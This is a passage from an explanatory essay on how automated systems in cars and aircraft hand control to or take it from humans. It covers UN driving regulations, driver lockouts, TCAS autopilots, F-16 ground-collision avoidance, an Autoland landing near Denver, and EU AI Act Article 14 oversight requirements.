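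Airlines already hold the data for a better test. They could match the recorded response to each advisory with the crew's roster, and compare crews early and late in their duty, by day and by night. They would need to pool their records to detect small differences. If a tenth of the roughly 1,000 advisories in the radar study had come at night, only a day-night difference of about ten percentage points or more would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The comparison should treat climb and descend advisories separately, because an autopilot that levels off as planned can make a crew appear to comply even if they did not respond.

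## Systems that hand back or take control themselves

Pilots fly only about half of their collision-avoidance system's instructions correctly. Airlines can train pilots harder, or manufacturers can let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. The argument for the autopilot is that tired or hurried people act late, and that a machine can detect when action is needed and act more safely than a person who responds late.

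The first premise holds better for hurried people than for tired ones, since sleepy students in the simulated plant detected a faulty aid more often than rested students did. The other two premises depend on whether the system hands control back to a person or takes it away.

### How a car asks its driver to take over

A conditionally automated car drives itself on certain roads and lets the driver do something else, as long as she can take over on request. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that do this at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. A takeover works like this:

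1. While driving, the car keeps checking that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it issues a takeover request.
2. The car also issues a request when it detects a fault, meets something it cannot handle (such as missing lane markings), or approaches a planned end, such as a motorway exit.
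3. The request combines a visual signal with sound or vibration. The car shuts off any film or game on its own screens, but keeps driving.
4. Within 4 seconds the request becomes more insistent, with vibration if there was none before.
5. The driver can take over by gripping the wheel, provided that the car detects that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. She can also steer, brake or accelerate against the system while holding the wheel.
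6. If she does not respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes fairly gently and stops. It will not drive itself again until she restarts it.

The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts to stop, but this does not guarantee her 10 seconds before she reaches a hazard. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary, whether or not it has asked her to take over.

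For a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the hardest it should normally brake. It therefore has to make the request at least about 520 metres before the motorway ends.

Ten seconds is enough time for most drivers to respond to the request. With the illustrative spread of response times from the lorry example, about 14% of drivers would not have responded when the request becomes more insistent, but only about one in 1,000 would not have responded after 10 seconds. A driver who has fallen asleep is likely to be among those who don't respond, but the design doesn't depend on her because the car stops if nobody acts. An autopilot generally stays on in that situation.

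The stop is also the weakest part of the design. The car must choose the least risky stopping place it can reach, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its own lane, where another vehicle might hit it on a dark motorway. The third premise is therefore well supported if the car can reach the hard shoulder, but otherwise doubtful.

More such rules are coming. The UN adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, No. 185, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). China has published its first mandatory standard for vehicles that can drive themselves under limited conditions, and TechNode reports that it will take effect on 1 July 2027.

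### Warnings and lockouts

Far more cars have driver assistance, which the driver must supervise constantly. In China, 70% of new passenger cars now have systems that both steer and control speed, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). With driver assistance, the car has to check that the driver is still paying attention.

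The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024. It sets a deadline for each step, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

| Latest time for each step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if her eyes are on the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
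| Alert to take direct control | 13 s | No set time |
| Car starts to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in 18 seconds. In the Tempe crash, the Uber operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, so a car following this timetable would have prompted her with about one second left. These limits do little about a single badly timed glance. The requirement that manufacturers also have a way of responding to several short glances in a row would have done more about her repeated glances earlier in the trip.

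If the car has had to begin stopping itself more than once, the manufacturer must ensure that the assistance stays off until the driver next restarts the car. This lockout is lenient, because a driver can twice ignore every warning until the car begins to stop, and then clear the block by switching the car off and on.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US after the road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose automatic steering for about a week, which is harder to evade than a lockout that ends when the car restarts.

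China's new safety standard for assisted driving takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). The April draft would block the system for a set period after the car had intervened because the driver was disengaged, or after the driver had taken their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road too many times (the Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released, Clarifying Driver Responsibility* (2026)). A driver could therefore lose the system before the car had to stop itself. The same draft gave manufacturers 13 months after the standard takes effect to make new models comply and 25 months for models already approved, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. If the final version kept those periods, some cars will not have to comply until February 2029.

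There is little evidence that any of this prevents crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update had worked, after learning of 20 crashes in updated cars. Judging whether the update reduced the risk would also require knowing how far those cars had driven. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the Chinese delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and Norway's delegate raised a similar question. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the reply that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. The chair said the group would welcome safety data.

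The meeting nevertheless approved further amendments and sent them to a vote in June. They would allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task.

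Cars also fail to detect some of their own mistakes. NHTSA is investigating reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and it had received 62 complaints by December 2025. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning. The second premise therefore holds for a driver's hands and eyes, but much less well for the driver's thoughts or the car's own errors.

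### Whether a drowsy driver should lose the assistance

A lockout can discourage behavior a driver controls, such as reading her phone, but it can't make a drowsy driver alert. If the car stops helping, a drowsy driver may pull over, or she may keep driving by hand and drift out of her lane.

Let *g* be the risk of an accident on the rest of the trip if the assistance stays on, *h* the risk if she drives by hand, and *q* the share of locked-out drivers who stop and rest. Suppose that resting removes the risk and that nobody stops while the assistance is on. Withdrawing it then makes trips safer on average when

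(1 − *q*) × *h* < *g*

which is the same as *q* > 1 − *g*/*h*.

| Risk by hand, compared with assisted | Share who must stop for the lockout to help |
|---|---|
| The same or lower | Any |
| 1.25 times as high | More than 20% |
| Twice as high | More than 50% |
| Four times as high | More than 75% |

Nobody has measured these risks well enough to choose a row. Supervising brings out sleepiness that driving by hand can hide, so *h* may be closer to *g* than it seems. Regulation 171 also requires cars to have emergency braking and a system that warns of or prevents lane departure, and a lockout can leave these on. However, 62% of the drivers in Nordhoff and colleagues' survey said they do not disengage when they notice they are becoming sleepy. They may be just as reluctant to end the trip.

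The regulation leaves this open. If a driver has given no input for a long time, the car must check whether she is disengaged, for example by looking for drowsiness, and take "appropriate countermeasures". A separate UN regulation on drowsiness and attention was up for possible adoption in March 2026, according to a document in EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

A better design would probably keep the assistance on while urging the driver to stop at the next rest area, then prevent her from restarting it until she had rested. If she stopped responding, the car would stop by itself. This would avoid leaving a sleepy driver to steer just when the evidence that she is unfit to do so is strongest.

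### Autopilots that avoid other aircraft

Airbus offers two functions that address pilots' poor compliance with TCAS. One prevents some advisories by making the autopilot level off more gently when another aircraft is near. The other flies the avoidance manoeuvre if the autopilot is on, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot. If the autopilot is off, it shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre.

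TCAS issues the command that the autopilot follows, so the gain is in speed rather than detection. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute rises 175 feet during the five seconds that ICAO allows for a pilot's first response. An autopilot that starts at once could save most of that distance, which matters because the closest pass in the European radar data left 24 feet between aircraft.

Automatic flying does not guarantee compliance, though. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator study, it increased the share of runs in which crews complied fully, but greatly reduced the percentage of time in compliance during *crossing climbs*, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Both can happen together. For example, if crews comply throughout six of ten manual runs and 90% of the time in the other four, the average is 96%. If the autopilot raises the number of perfect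 runs to eight, but crews comply only 20% of the time in the other two, the average falls to 84%.

One possible reason is that some pilots disconnected the autopilot because climbing towards another aircraft looked wrong. If so, a pilot who distrusts an automatic manoeuvre may do worse than one who flies it by hand a little slowly, and training should include the manoeuvres that look most alarming.

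### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force's F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

The system is useful when a pilot cannot make decisions, because it does not rely on the pilot to heed a warning or follow a rule. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he was unconscious, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

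The Air Force and the manufacturer credit the system with saving at least a dozen pilots. This is strong evidence that it can work, because few of these aircraft would have recovered without it. The count does not give a success rate, because it leaves out dives the system failed to stop and pull-ups the pilot did not need.

The designers ranked avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene. As with automatic braking, waiting gives the system better evidence and makes needless interventions rare, so pilots are less likely to switch it off.

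### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, two pilots let Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system, land their aircraft, although the company operating the aircraft said both were fit to fly. Autoland is meant mainly for passengers whose pilot has collapsed. Someone can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

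AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The King Air had left Aspen with no passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. An automated voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in 19 minutes. The aircraft landed there safely.

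The operator said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not keep some of the emergency functions without keeping them all. They watched its performance and were ready to take over.

Garmin acknowledged the landing, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the emergency system had been activated. The headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* slightly overstates the crew's role. According to the operator, the system started by itself and the crew only decided to leave it on.

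The reasons are less certain because they come from the operator's chief executive, who had an interest in showing that his pilots were fit. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, found it unclear why the crew made no radio calls of their own. But another pilot told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. That supports the claim that at least one of the crew was conscious.

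If the account is right, the threshold formula supports the crew's choice. Suppose a failing Autoland causes an accident 30% of the time when the pilots are watching it (*a* = 0.3) and 10% of the time if they take over at once (*m*₁ = 0.1). If flying by hand in clear weather carries a one in 10,000 risk of an accident, the pilots should disengage Autoland when the chance that it is failing exceeds 0.05%. If masks, ice and mountains raise that risk to one in 100, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. These figures are illustrative, but manual flying was clearly more dangerous than usual, and the crew apparently had no sign that Autoland was failing.

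Lack of oxygen, like lack of sleep, can also impair a pilot's judgment without her noticing. That is a further reason to leave a working system on, at least until the aircraft is low enough for her to breathe normally.

The choice had drawbacks, because controllers heard that the pilot was incapacitated and closed the airport to other traffic. A system that let a conscious crew keep the automatic landing but correct the message would have been more useful. One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first landing.

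### Who should have the last word

The pilots near Denver used their authority to leave the automation on. It is harder to decide whether an automated system should ever keep control when a human tries to take over.

The introduction to UN Regulation 157 says that the driver can override the system at any time, but later clauses allow exceptions. The car may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay switching off until the danger has passed.

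A crash in Texas, in which a Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, illustrates the case for such an exception. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor. UNECE requires driver-assistance systems to let drivers override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. Ignoring the accelerator might be safer when a car recognises a house ahead, but if the car mistook a shadow for a house, the driver could be unable to get out of a lorry's way.

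The first objection to giving machines authority is that their sensors can be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one false reading. Designers can require two sensors to agree before the system acts. If each gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000, and the faults are independent, both do so on one flight in 10 billion. However, a fault in either sensor then disables the protection, which happens on about one flight in 50,000. This is acceptable for a last-resort system, because the crew are normally flying safely without its help, but the benefit is smaller if the same ice can block both sensors, since their faults are then not independent.

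Critics also fear that people will lose their skills. How much this matters depends on how often the automation acts. A pilot can expect a TCAS advisory only about once in nine years, so an autopilot that responds to it takes away almost no practice, and the pilot can rehearse in a simulator. A self-driving car takes away hours of ordinary driving every week, then returns control in difficult situations. The car's ability to stop itself only partly solves this problem, because most drivers will take over when asked, whether or not they can still drive well.

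The third objection is that nobody will know who is responsible. Under Regulation 171 the driver is responsible throughout, and cannot claim as a defence that the car was steering. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the driver in Texas faces a manslaughter charge. Under Regulation 157 the car drives, even while it waits for the driver to respond to its request to take over. Glancing at a screen can therefore be misuse in one car and permitted in another, and a driver who owns both could confuse the rules.

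The usual response is to keep records. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted, so investigators can establish who had control. They still have to decide how responsible a driver is if she took over one second before a crash. A fair rule would give her some time after a takeover before holding her fully responsible. ETSC wants an independent EU agency to investigate such crashes, which would at least let regulators learn from them.

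### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
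- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A stop control like the cutout switches on the Ethiopian 737 MAX would not meet Article 14's requirement for a halt "in a safe state", because the switches stopped the software but left the aircraft badly out of trim. Article 14 does not specify when an overseer should stop a system, mention fatigue or set a minimum time to decide. A provider could therefore supply a well-designed stop button to someone who is at the end of a double shift and has two seconds to press it.

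The article also applies less directly to pilots and drivers than to plant operators. The Act leaves cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment mainly to their own safety laws, though lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws. By contrast, its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and in managing road traffic.

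These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the systems on that list. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. As of late 2026, Article 14 does not yet require any provider to install a stop button.
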